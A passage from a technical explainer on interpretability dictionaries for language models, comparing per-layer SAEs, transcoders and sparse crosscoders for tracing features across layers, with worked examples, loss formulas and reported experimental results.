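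With a separate SAE for the stream at each layer, features 1 and 2 each appear five times, from $L$ to $L+4$, and feature 3 appears three times, from $L+2$ to $L+4$, which makes 13 nodes. If arrows connect only neighbouring layers, the graph has 14 arrows. Ten of them link copies of the same feature (four each for features 1 and 2, and two for feature 3) and show only that the feature is still there. The other four show the actual computation, with an arrow from each of features 1 and 2 to feature 3 at both of the layers that compute it.

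The ideal graph has three nodes and two arrows, one from Copenhagen to Denmark and one from "the answer should be a country" to Denmark. Tracing from Copenhagen to Denmark takes one step. In the 13-node graph, two four-step routes lead from Copenhagen at layer $L$ to Denmark at layer $L+4$. They differ only in whether they switch to Denmark at layer $L+2$ or $L+3$.

The smaller graph omits the fact that two layers took part in computing Denmark. That probably matters little to someone who wants to know which concepts led to the answer, but it matters for predicting what happens when layer $L+2$ is damaged.

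### Stream graphs and transcoder graphs

The count of 13 applies to dictionaries trained on the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders do not produce the same duplicates.

The circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M mentioned earlier are stream graphs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained 19 SAEs to build them, one for the embeddings and one each for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of each of the six layers. Edges from one stream dictionary to another connect only neighbouring layers. A feature that lasts from layer 1 to layer 4 therefore has to appear as a node at every layer from 1 to 4, even if nothing happens to it.

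Marks and colleagues estimate the importance of an edge between neighbouring stream features by

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial s} - \sum_{m}\frac{\partial d}{\partial m}\frac{\partial m}{\partial s}\right)(s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $s$ and $d$ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and $y$ measures the behaviour, such as how much more likely the model is to output "are" than "is". The values $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{patch}}$ are the earlier feature's activations on two prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The sum over $m$ subtracts influence that passes through attention and MLP features between the two layers, since other edges already represent it, and leaves the influence that travels straight along the stream. A feature that is simply copied exerts all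 of its influence this way, so the edge gets its full weight even though no layer computed anything.

Pruning doesn't solve this. Marks and colleagues keep nodes whose estimated effect on the behaviour is above a threshold. If a feature persists unchanged through four layers that make little other use of it, changing it at any of them has about the same effect on the output, so the copies pass or fail the threshold together. In one agreement circuit, 86 nodes passed. Marks and colleagues published the full diagram without merging similar features, along with a summary diagram in which they sorted the nodes by hand into a few groups, such as detectors of the subject's number.

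A per-layer transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output, not the contents of the residual stream. Suppose Copenhagen is present in the stream at layer 5, but the MLP there neither adds to it nor uses it. A transcoder feature that activated for Copenhagen would increase the sparsity penalty without reducing the prediction error, so training discourages it. The graph also needs no node to carry the vector forward, because the number of layers between two features makes no difference in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for direct effects. The later feature reads the copied vector directly.

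Duplicates of the same feature in a transcoder graph therefore come from MLPs that write it again. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes transcoders for single layers as tending to rediscover a separate version of a feature at each layer while it continues to influence the model. Shi and colleagues say more cautiously that a persistent feature "can be relearned separately by every per-layer dictionary". For transcoders, this should happen under amplification or cross-layer superposition, but persistence alone shouldn't be enough. The differences are:

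| Cause | What later MLPs write | Graph from stream SAEs | Graph from per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | none of the feature | a node at every layer | one node, with direct edges to later features |
| Amplification | more of the feature, because they read it | a node at every layer | a chain of nodes |
| Cross-layer superposition | another part of the feature, from the same inputs | a node at every layer once the feature appears | nodes side by side |

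In the Copenhagen example, assume that only one MLP wrote each of features 1 and 2, and that it did so before layer $L$. The transcoder graph then has one node for each of these features and two for Denmark, because the MLPs at $L+2$ and $L+3$ both write it. That gives four nodes and four arrows, which is far closer to the ideal graph than to the 13-node one. If the MLP at $L+3$ also responds to the Denmark vector from $L+2$, a fifth arrow connects the two Denmark nodes.

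Dunefsky and colleagues came across a real case like this when they tried to work out what a layer 8 feature in GPT-2 small responds to from its circuit alone, without reading the text that activates it. On one strongly activating token, two of the largest contributions came from layer 0 features that respond to semicolons. Another came from a layer 6 feature, whose strongest connections from layer 0 included the same two semicolon features. From these connections, and from features for surnames and years at earlier tokens, they guessed that the layer 8 feature fires on semicolons inside citations. They then read the text and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

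The layer 0 features reached layer 8 directly, so no semicolon node was needed at the layers between. In a graph made from stream SAEs, a semicolon feature that persisted from the output of layer 0 to the input of layer 8 would have needed eight nodes. Transcoders do still produce near-duplicates. The layer 6 feature is one, since it also responds to semicolons and contributes to the same later feature. Other layers may have had weaker semicolon features too, because the search keeps only the largest contributions. The two semicolon features within layer 0 show that a single dictionary can also contain near-duplicates, which merging across layers would not remove.

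Some features that look like duplicates in a transcoder graph compute different things. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so the label describes what the feature reads, not what it writes. Three features that are active on the word "Copenhagen" could easily get the same label, even if one writes more of the Copenhagen vector, another writes Denmark, and a third writes something about ports. Merging them would combine different computations.

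When amplification is real, the graph quickly gets crowded. If seven layers each have a Copenhagen feature that reads what all the earlier ones wrote, the seven nodes have 21 edges among them. A route from the first to the last can include or skip each of the five in between, so there are $2^5 = 32$ routes, with between one and six edges each. Cross-layer superposition adds nodes but needn't make routes longer, because parallel copies read the same inputs and don't depend on one another.

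### Chain-breaking

Long chains are also fragile. A researcher can trace the last Copenhagen feature back to the word "Copenhagen" only if the dictionary at each layer has learned that layer's version of the feature. If one amplification feature is missing, the trace can't continue past that point, a failure Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking".

The odds get worse with length. Suppose a chain has seven links and each dictionary captures its link with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all seven are there is

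$$0.9^{7} \approx 0.48.$$

Even if each dictionary succeeds 90% of the time, more than half of such chains would have at least one gap. For 90% of chains to be complete, each dictionary would have to succeed about 98.5% of the time. A single feature covering the whole chain would need only one success.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that the dictionaries fail independently. Dictionaries of similar size, trained on the same text, are likely to miss many of the same rare concepts. If they always failed together, all seven links would be present 90% of the time. The true figure for a chain like this would then lie between 48% and 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

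The effect of a missing feature also depends on the graph. Suppose an attribution graph uses per-layer transcoders, and the layer 4 transcoder has no Copenhagen feature even though the layer 4 MLP amplifies Copenhagen. The vector that the MLP writes is then part of the transcoder's error. The Copenhagen feature at layer 5 receives a strong edge from the layer 4 error node, and this part of the trace stops there. But the layer 5 feature also reads what layers 1 to 3 wrote, because those vectors are still in the residual stream. In the example with 32 routes, removing one of the five middle features leaves 16 routes.

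The gap is therefore most serious when a feature gets most of its input from the layer just before it. Feature drift makes this more likely. Suppose a feature's direction turns at each layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 between neighbouring versions, and each turn is unrelated to the earlier ones. Six layers apart, the similarity is $0.7^6$, or about 0.12. A late feature would then barely respond to the early copies, and a missing link from the layer just before it would remove most of its input.

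Stream graphs have the opposite weakness. Their edges can't skip a layer, so a trace can't bypass a missing stream feature by going straight to an earlier copy. However, Marks and colleagues allow edges to run into error nodes as well as out of them. A trace can then pass through the error node at one layer and continue to a recognizable feature further back, although nobody can interpret the step through the error node.

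### Grouping similar features after training

One remedy is to train a separate dictionary for each layer, group the matching features, and draw each group as one node. This doesn't change the dictionaries, so it works on existing ones. Lindsey and colleagues say it might in theory achieve the same consolidation as training one dictionary across layers. They suggest clustering features by how similar their activations are, but expect this to be difficult in practice, mainly because SAE training involves randomness.

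Two dictionaries can divide the same information differently. One might have a feature for Copenhagen and another for Danish cities in general. The dictionary for the next layer might have a feature for Copenhagen in travel writing, another for Copenhagen in news reports, and none for Danish cities. Both could reconstruct the stream equally well. A clustering program then has no correct pairing to find, so it has to either leave some features unmatched or group them all together, which also merges Copenhagen with other Danish cities.

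Any such program also needs a similarity threshold, and the share of features that seem to persist depends heavily on it. Drift makes the choice harder. If the program joins every pair of neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the first and last members of a seven-layer group could have a similarity of about 0.12, as in the calculation above. If it requires every member to resemble every other, it will split a feature that persists but slowly changes direction into several groups. Comparing activations instead of directions avoids this problem, but it groups together features that activate on the same word and write different things.

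Which features belong together can also depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For the acronym, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so it made sense to treat them as one. On a prompt about digital photography, the differences between them might matter. A fixed clustering of the dictionary would have to group them the same way for both prompts.

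That is partly why Ameisen and colleagues build their supernodes by hand. They group features that activate in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges in the graph, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They say this is laborious and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to check whether a mechanism is the same on two prompts, because different members of a group may be active on each.

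Later work has tried to automate the process. The pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) first keeps the smallest set of features whose combined influence on the answer reaches a chosen level, typically cutting 600–5,000 features to 200–700. It then sorts these into supernodes that match concepts, using a record of how each feature activates across prompts. To test the groups, it changes their activations in the model and compares the effect with that of changing the same number of random features from outside the groups, spread over the same layers. This is a good control for whether the groups matter to the answer, but it can't show that the members of a group are copies of one feature, since a group containing several successive steps of a computation could affect the answer just as strongly.

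Related features at different depths often aren't copies, so grouping them risks merging successive steps of a computation. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues number sequences. Its early features detect particular tokens, such as "3". Later features represent the number more generally and also respond to "iii" and "Three". Someone simplifying the graph could reasonably group all of these as "three", which would hide the step in which the model maps different symbols to the same number.

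Merging can also erase the order of events from the graph. If an early copy of feature A drives feature B, and B drives a later copy of A, the original graph runs in one direction. Merging the copies of A turns this path into a loop between A and B.

Grouping also doesn't fully repair a broken chain. If the fourth of seven Copenhagen features is missing, the other six can still form a group, and a reader can follow the group back to the word "Copenhagen" without noticing the gap. But the influence that came through the fourth layer still ends at an error node, so the graph understates the word's influence on the answer. Grouping can't fix this because it can only combine features that are already in a dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues instead make grouping part of training, so that one feature has to account for its own traces in several layers.

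## The crosscoder, October 2024: one dictionary for many layers

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the sparse crosscoder in a research note on 25 October 2024. They call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting. A crosscoder takes the vectors from several layers at one token position, computes a single activation for each feature, and rebuilds every layer's vector from those activations. A Copenhagen feature that lasts from layer 4 to layer 7 can be one entry in the dictionary, whereas separate SAEs would need four, one for each layer.

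### One activation, a direction for each layer

In the basic version, the feature activations $f$ and the reconstructions $\hat{x}^{\ell}$ are

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell \in L} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell},$$

where $L$ is the set of layers that the crosscoder covers. Every layer has its own encoder matrix, but the sum comes before the ReLU, so weak evidence from several layers can together switch a feature on. Every layer also has its own decoder matrix. A feature therefore has one activation per token and a separate decoder vector for each layer.

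Suppose a crosscoder covers layers 4 and 5 of a model whose stream has two dimensions. The Copenhagen direction turns by 90 degrees between the layers, and the stream is (4, 1) at layer 4 and (1, 4) at layer 5. The Copenhagen feature has encoder vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) and a bias of zero, so each layer contributes 2 and the activation is 4. Its decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it adds (4, 0) to the reconstruction of layer 4 and (0, 4) to that of layer 5. Other features have to supply the rest. The two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, so a program that matched features by direction would treat them as unrelated.

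A crosscoder treats features in different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same data, even if their directions differ. It can therefore merge features whose direction drifts from layer to layer. The shared dictionary that Yun and colleagues fitted to BERT instead identifies a feature by its direction and lets its activation differ between layers.

One drawback of the new criterion is that a feature's relative strength across layers is the same for every token, because the feature has only one activation per token and its decoder vectors are fixed. The BERT feature for "left" narrowed with depth to the verb, so a crosscoder can't represent it as one feature. It would need something like one feature for the verb in all layers and another for the remaining senses in the early layers.

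Two different concepts can also end up in one feature. If the stream contains Denmark at layer 9 on exactly the tokens where it contains Copenhagen at layer 4, a single feature could write Copenhagen at layer 4 and Denmark at layer 9 and reconstruct both layers well. In practice Aarhus leads to Denmark too, which gives training a reason to separate the city from the country, but that reason is absent when only one input leads to a given answer. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the reconstruction error is computed separately for each layer, so it doesn't push a feature to represent the same thing in two layers.

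### The loss

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \|x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \Big(\sum_{\ell \in L} \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\Big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. (Lindsey and colleagues leave $\lambda$ out of their formula, though they used a fixed coefficient in training.) Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vectors closes the loophole described earlier for SAEs, because halving an activation and doubling the decoder vectors leaves the penalty unchanged.

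Lindsey and colleagues also rescale each layer's activations before training so that every layer contributes about equally to the loss. Without this step, late layers would dominate the loss wherever the residual stream grows with depth. In the GPT-2 XL example, the residual stream vector is nearly five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5, so the same relative error would add about 24 times as much to the loss at layer 41.

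SAEs and transcoders are special cases of this design. If $L$ contains one layer, each sum over layers has a single term and the equations become those of an SAE. If the decoder then predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, they become those of a per-layer transcoder. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes SAEs, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders as differing only in their inputs and outputs.

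### Adding the decoder norms or joining them

The inner sum in the penalty was a deliberate choice. An obvious alternative is to join all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end and take the length of the resulting long vector, which is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\ell \in L} \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|^2}.$$

Take a feature with a decoder norm of 1 in each of nine layers and an activation of 1. The sum of its norms is 9, and the joined norm is $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine separate features, each with norm 1 in one layer, cost 9 either way:

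| | Sum of norms | Joined norm |
|---|---|---|
| One feature in nine layers | 9 | 3 |
| Nine features in one layer each | 9 | 9 |

The joined norm thus penalizes one merged feature much less than separate features in each layer, while the sum penalizes them equally. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, partly to compare the crosscoder's loss with that of separate SAEs. Under the joined norm, a crosscoder could achieve a lower loss just by spreading its features over layers, even if it described no layer any better. The sum is also better suited to finding features that belong to particular layers. They recommend the joined norm when neither the comparison nor layer-specific features matter, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model.

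If merging features across layers doesn't lower the summed penalty, the main pressure to merge comes from the limited size of the dictionary. Using one feature for nine layers, instead of nine separate ones, leaves eight entries free for other concepts. That pressure is indirect, and a crosscoder with spare entries could keep near-copies at no extra penalty.

Starting values can also influence the merging. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) initialized the crosscoders in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, from SAEs already trained on single layers. Simply joining these SAEs produced features from different layers that represented more or less the same concept. The researchers therefore worked through the layers from the earliest, and each time they picked a feature, they excluded the most similar ones in later layers. The crosscoder's decoder vectors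 stayed fairly close to their starting values during training, so some of the merging probably happened before training. Like other methods that match features by direction, this step can miss copies whose direction changes across layers.

The two penalties also treat weak decoder vectors differently. Fix a feature's activation at 1, and let $c_{\ell}$ be the length of the vector it should write at layer $\ell$ for a perfect reconstruction. Minimizing the squared error plus the penalty gives the length it actually learns:

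$$d_{\ell}^{\text{sum}} = \max\left(c_{\ell} - \frac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right), \qquad d_{\ell}^{\text{joined}} = c_{\ell}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2C}\right), \quad C = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} c_{\ell}^2},$$

where the second formula holds as long as $C$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The sum subtracts the same amount in every layer, so a short vector disappears. The joined norm shrinks all the vectors in the same proportion, so a short one survives as long as the feature does. For example, let the ideal length be 1 in nine layers and 0.15 in a tenth, with $\lambda = 0.4$. Under the sum, the nine vectors shrink to 0.8 and the tenth to zero. Under the joined norm, they shrink to about 0.93 and 0.14.

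With the sum, a decoder norm of zero doesn't prove that a feature is absent from a layer. This problem has appeared in practice when crosscoders are used to compare two models, with one decoder vector per model for each feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many features had a decoder norm near zero for the base model and so seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of these were misleading. In some cases the penalty had removed a decoder vector that the base model's reconstruction needed, and in others different features already covered the same information. Both problems largely went away when Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. They didn't test a crosscoder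 across layers, but the penalty has the same form there, so similar errors are likely.

The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2025 instead uses the joined norm, which penalizes a feature less for writing to many layers.

### Which layers a feature reads and writes

The basic crosscoder reads every layer and writes to every layer, which Lindsey and colleagues call acausal. They also define two designs with restrictions. In a weakly causal crosscoder, a feature can't write to any layer earlier than the ones it reads. In a strictly causal one, it can write only to vectors that the model computes after the ones it reads. These are the forms that they experimented with, next to the two single-layer dictionaries:

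| Dictionary | What a feature reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | one layer's stream | the same layer's stream |
| Per-layer transcoder | one MLP's input | the same MLP's output |
| Acausal crosscoder | the stream at every layer | the stream at every layer |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | the stream at one layer | the stream at that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal crosscoder (cross-layer transcoder) | the stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

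Later papers often use just "causal", and its meaning varies. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the word for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones, while the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also allows a feature to read the layer it reconstructs.

An acausal crosscoder can show which concepts are present and how strongly each layer represents them, but its features can't serve as nodes in a causal graph. Suppose Copenhagen is in the residual stream from layer 1 and causes the Denmark vector to first appear at layer 8. Denmark at layer 8 is then useful evidence for Copenhagen, so training may well give the Copenhagen feature an encoder vector that reads it. If so, deleting Denmark at layer 8 will weaken the Copenhagen feature and change the crosscoder's reconstruction of layer 1, even though nothing at layer 8 can affect layer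 1 in the model. Computing direct effects from the weights has the same problem, because it can produce arrows in both directions between Copenhagen and Denmark without showing which one is real.

Restricting each encoder to one layer removes this confusion. A layer-1 feature's activation then depends only on what the model has computed by layer 1, so features have a definite order and arrows can run only forwards. McDougall and colleagues say they made their crosscoders weakly causal for the same reason, to keep features from using later layers to encode earlier ones. Their crosscoders cover only four layers of each model, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth.

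A weakly causal crosscoder still has a circular step within each layer. Suppose the MLP in layer 9 computes Denmark from Copenhagen, and the Denmark feature both reads the stream on entry to layer 10 and helps reconstruct it there. A researcher who breaks that stream down into contributions from features will attribute much of the Denmark vector to the Denmark feature itself, which doesn't show where it came from. Linking it to Copenhagen takes a further step, such as removing Copenhagen from the model and recording what happens to Denmark.

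In a strictly causal crosscoder, no feature contributes to its own input. A cross-layer transcoder feature at layer 10 reads the residual stream before that layer's MLP runs, and writes only to the outputs of that MLP and later ones. Its input comes from the embedding, attention, earlier features and reconstruction error, so researchers can compute the connections into it from the weights, as with per-layer transcoders.

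Attention is the main gap, since a strictly causal crosscoder that predicts MLP outputs does not capture what attention layers compute. Lindsey and colleagues suggest holding each prompt's attention pattern fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues later did, or adding a weakly causal crosscoder for the attention outputs. They also mention replacing the attention layers with interpretable ones.

### Hopping back from layer 10 to layer 1

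Once features have a definite order, a crosscoder can shorten a traced path. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a feature $i$ that reads layer 10 and a feature $j$ that reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers. For example, $i$ could represent Denmark and $j$ could represent Copenhagen.

The researcher starts by asking what activated the Denmark feature. Its encoder vector $e_i$ reads the stream at layer 10, which the crosscoder reconstructs as a sum of decoder vectors. As with transcoders, Copenhagen's direct effect is its activation times a dot product:

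$$A_{j \to i} = f_j \, (e_i \cdot d_j^{10}),$$

where $d_j^{10}$ is Copenhagen's decoder vector at layer 10. If this effect is large, the researcher next needs to know where the Copenhagen vector at layer 10 came from. With separate SAEs, the answer would be the Copenhagen feature at layer 9, then the one at layer 8, and so on, making nine arrows from layer 1 to layer 10. In the crosscoder, $f_j$ is the activation that the encoder computed at layer 1. The researcher can "hop back" to layer 1 at once and draw a single arrow. In the same way, three features could ideally replace the 13 nodes of the earlier example.

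This works even if the direction has drifted, because the feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer. Suppose the Copenhagen feature has activation 3, a decoder vector of (1, 0, 0) at layer 1 and one of (0, 0.8, 0.6) at layer 10. The Denmark feature's encoder vector is (0, 1, 0.5). The dot product at layer 10 is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the effect is 3 × 1.1 = 3.3. With the layer-1 decoder vector, the dot product would be zero, and Copenhagen would seem to have no effect.

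For a cross-layer transcoder the formula changes slightly, because its decoder vectors describe what each MLP adds and not everything in the stream. Leaving attention aside, the stream on entry to layer 10 contains what the MLPs in layers 1 to 9 wrote, so the effect is

$$A_{j \to i} = f_j \sum_{\ell=1}^{9} e_i \cdot d_j^{\ell}.$$

Decoder norms therefore mean different things in the two designs. If layer 1 writes Copenhagen and later layers just carry it along, a weakly causal crosscoder needs a decoder vector for it at every layer where it is present, but a cross-layer transcoder needs one only for the MLP that wrote it. If later MLPs write Copenhagen again, the cross-layer transcoder needs more decoder vectors, but the graph still has one Copenhagen node and one arrow to Denmark.

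The single arrow depends on a prediction learned from other text. A decoder vector at layer 10 represents what is usually in the stream there when the feature is active at layer 1. If layer 6 erased Copenhagen on one prompt, the crosscoder would still predict it at layer 10, and the reconstruction error would have to cancel the prediction. Even when the prediction is right, the arrow leaves out anything layers 2 to 9 did to keep the vector there. This is why Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal description probably differs from how the model itself works.

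## What crosscoders showed about features across layers

A crosscoder can simplify a circuit only if features often persist across several layers. If every feature belonged to a single layer, a shared dictionary would need as many entries as separate SAEs combined and would take much more compute to train. To test whether features persist, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer.

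### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

An SAE feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, while a feature in this crosscoder has 18 of each. If the stream has $d$ dimensions, passing one token through a crosscoder with $F$ features takes about

$$2 \times 18 \times d \times F$$

multiplications. Passing it through 18 SAEs with $F$ features each takes the same number. So a crosscoder with 10,000 features costs as much to train as 18 SAEs with 180,000 features between them. If the SAEs have only 10,000 features in total, they cost an eighteenth as much. A crosscoder therefore has to get far more out of each feature to be worth its cost.

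Lindsey and colleagues varied the dictionary size and the length of training to find the best dictionary size for each compute budget. They then compared the two methods in three ways:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss, for the same total number of features | The crosscoder's loss is much lower |
| Training compute, for the same loss | The crosscoder needs about twice as much at large budgets |
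| Reconstruction error, against the number of features active across the whole model | The crosscoder is clearly better |

Merging features across layers doesn't lower the summed penalty, so the loss measures how well a few features can describe each layer separately. The crosscoder still did much better with the same number of features, because one feature could serve several layers and leave others free. This is good evidence that the layers share a lot of information, but the crosscoder used far more compute to find it.

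The SAEs perform better at equal compute, but the crosscoder needs only twice the compute to match them. If the layers had nothing in common, the crosscoder would need a separate entry for every SAE feature, and each entry would take 18 times as much compute. The factor of two therefore suggests that one crosscoder feature replaces about nine SAE features. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both methods train for the same number of steps.

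The number of active features across the whole model matters most for circuits, because each active feature is a potential node in a graph. Suppose 50 SAE features are active at each of the 18 layers on some token, or 900 in all. If each were one of nine copies of a feature that persists for nine layers, a crosscoder could describe the same token with 100 features. Lindsey and colleagues call the benefit they measured "dramatic", and the joined norm described earlier would probably increase that benefit. But a lower count doesn't show that the crosscoder merged the right features, since merging the features for Copenhagen and Denmark would also lower the count.

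### How features form and fade

To see how far features extend across layers, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features at each of the 18 layers, scaling each feature so that its largest norm was 1. Most features' norms peaked at one layer and were lower before and after it. Some norms dropped sharply, leaving the feature in only a few layers. More often the decline was gradual, and many features kept a substantial norm in most or all layers.

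Copying would produce a gradual decline after the peak. The crosscoder works with rescaled activations, so a feature's decoder norm shrinks as its share of the residual stream shrinks. At GPT-2 XL's average growth rate, the norm would fall to 67% of its peak after nine layers. Copying can't easily explain a sudden drop. Either a later layer cancelled the vector, or the sparsity penalty removed a decoder vector that was already short.

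The gradual rise before the peak is harder to interpret, since cross-layer superposition and amplification would both produce it, and averaging over tokens could too. Each decoder vector has to fit all the tokens on which its feature is active. Suppose the model computes Denmark at layer 6 on half of those tokens and at layer 9 on the other half. The best-fitting decoder vectors for layers 6 to 8 then have about half their full length, even though Denmark appears all at once on every token. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that the feature forms gradually on any particular token.

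Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, so each feature had 30 decoder norms. They summarized these norms as combinations of four patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The other two covered middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. The researchers chose the number of patterns, so it isn't evidence of how many natural stages there are. But the grouping suggests that features tend to spread over neighbouring depths more than over the whole model, which is consistent with the peaks in the 18-layer model.

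### Why directions drift

Lindsey and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder vectors across layers and found three kinds of behaviour among their examples. Some features' vectors changed direction about as quickly as their norms shrank. Others kept a fairly stable direction wherever their norm was large. Still others lasted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 features, most directions were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high.

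Copying alone would leave these directions unchanged. To turn a vector of length 1 to a new direction with cosine similarity $c$ while keeping its length, later layers have to add a vector of length

$$\sqrt{2 - 2c}.$$

Even moderate drift in a feature's direction requires later layers to write a large vector. If the feature's decoder vectors at two layers have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.7, the difference between them is about 0.77 times that length.

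To find out what one MLP contributes, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder whose features read the stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. For each feature, they compared the decoder norms in the two places and found three distinct groups:

| Where the feature has most of its decoder norm | What the MLP appears to do |
|---|---|
| The stream before the MLP | It leaves the feature alone |
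| Both places | It writes the feature again |
| The MLP's output | It computes the feature |

The newly computed features were often more abstract than their inputs. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", while its inputs each responded to one of these words in certain contexts. Lindsey and colleagues describe this pattern as anecdotal. The boundaries between the groups may be less sharp than they look, because the sparsity penalty can push a decoder norm to zero even when the feature is present. Minder and colleagues found this when comparing two models.

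The features relevant to drift are those that appear in both the MLP's output and the residual stream. For features with 30 to 70% of their decoder norm in the MLP's output, the directions in the two places were positively correlated, but the correlation was fairly low on average and varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues infer that MLPs pass on many features in a different direction without changing what activates them.

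For example, suppose the stream represents a feature as (1, 0), and the MLP writes the same feature as (0.3, 0.95). The cosine similarity between these vectors is about 0.3. After the MLP, the stream contains (1.3, 0.95), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.81 with the original direction. A few layers like this would rotate the feature far from its original direction. The MLP only partly amplifies the feature, because most of what it writes points in a new direction.

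Drift doesn't show that the original vector has gone. Suppose Copenhagen is (1, 0, 0) in the residual stream, and a later MLP adds Denmark as (0, 1, 0) whenever Copenhagen is present. The best decoder vector for the Copenhagen feature may then be (1, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. The crosscoder shows drift even though the model has copied Copenhagen unchanged and only added Denmark. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors can't distinguish this case from one where the model re-encodes Copenhagen itself. The result rules out copying as the full explanation for a feature's persistence, but copying may still explain a large part of it.

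*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measures drift without a dictionary. The researchers defined a concept's direction at each layer as the average activation on examples that contain the concept minus the average on examples that do not. They compared the directions at the start and end of the range of layers in which the model comes to separate the two sets of examples, and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.285. This is far above chance, since two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.02. But it is slightly below the loose cutoff of 0.3 that Cho and colleagues used to match features by direction.

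This figure probably overstates how much individual features rotate. The direction is noisy at the start of the range, where the two sets of examples are only beginning to separate, and noise lowers the cosine. The difference between the two averages also includes anything else that distinguishes the examples, so it can change as later layers add related information. Still, the agreement with the crosscoder results makes it unlikely that drift is only a side effect of training crosscoders.

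### Limiting the layers a feature can use

Many features are strong in only part of the model, so giving every crosscoder feature 18 encoder and 18 decoder vectors seems wasteful. Lindsey and colleagues tried limiting each feature to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. With $K = 1$ this is a set of separate SAEs, and with $K = 18$ it is the full crosscoder.

The loss fell fairly steadily over the whole range of window sizes $K$, so no window size stood out as the best compromise. If most features lasted about five layers, the loss should have fallen quickly up to $K = 5$ and then levelled off. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute. This is what one would expect if features last for very different numbers of layers, as the norm plots suggest.

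For circuits, the weakly causal crosscoder is the more important variant. It needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to perform equally well. One likely reason is that each feature reads only one layer, so it can't combine weak evidence from several. A concept that first becomes readable at layer 3 on some tokens and at layer 7 on others may also need two features, one for each layer.

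However, each feature in the weakly causal crosscoder takes less compute to train. If the features are spread evenly over the 18 layers, each has one encoder vector and an average of 9.5 decoder vectors. That makes 10.5 vectors, compared with 36 in the acausal crosscoder, so each feature takes about 3.4 times less compute. This roughly offsets the extra compute needed for the larger dictionary, which agrees with the measurements. The weakly causal crosscoder used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one and slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs.

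Most of a weakly causal crosscoder's compute goes to its decoder vectors. Nearly all features are inactive on any given token, so software that skips the inactive ones could save most of that compute. Lindsey and colleagues did not use such software in this comparison, but they think it might let weakly causal crosscoders reach the same loss as SAEs with less compute.

### Later crosscoders

The 18-layer comparison covers a single model, and Lindsey and colleagues did not systematically test whether people can understand the features. They report only their impression that crosscoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features, and that features peaking at a given layer resemble those of an SAE trained on that layer. Later studies using other models are less favourable on some points.

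Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They measured how evenly each feature uses the eight layers by

$$c = \frac{\sum_{\ell} v_{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} v_{\ell}},$$

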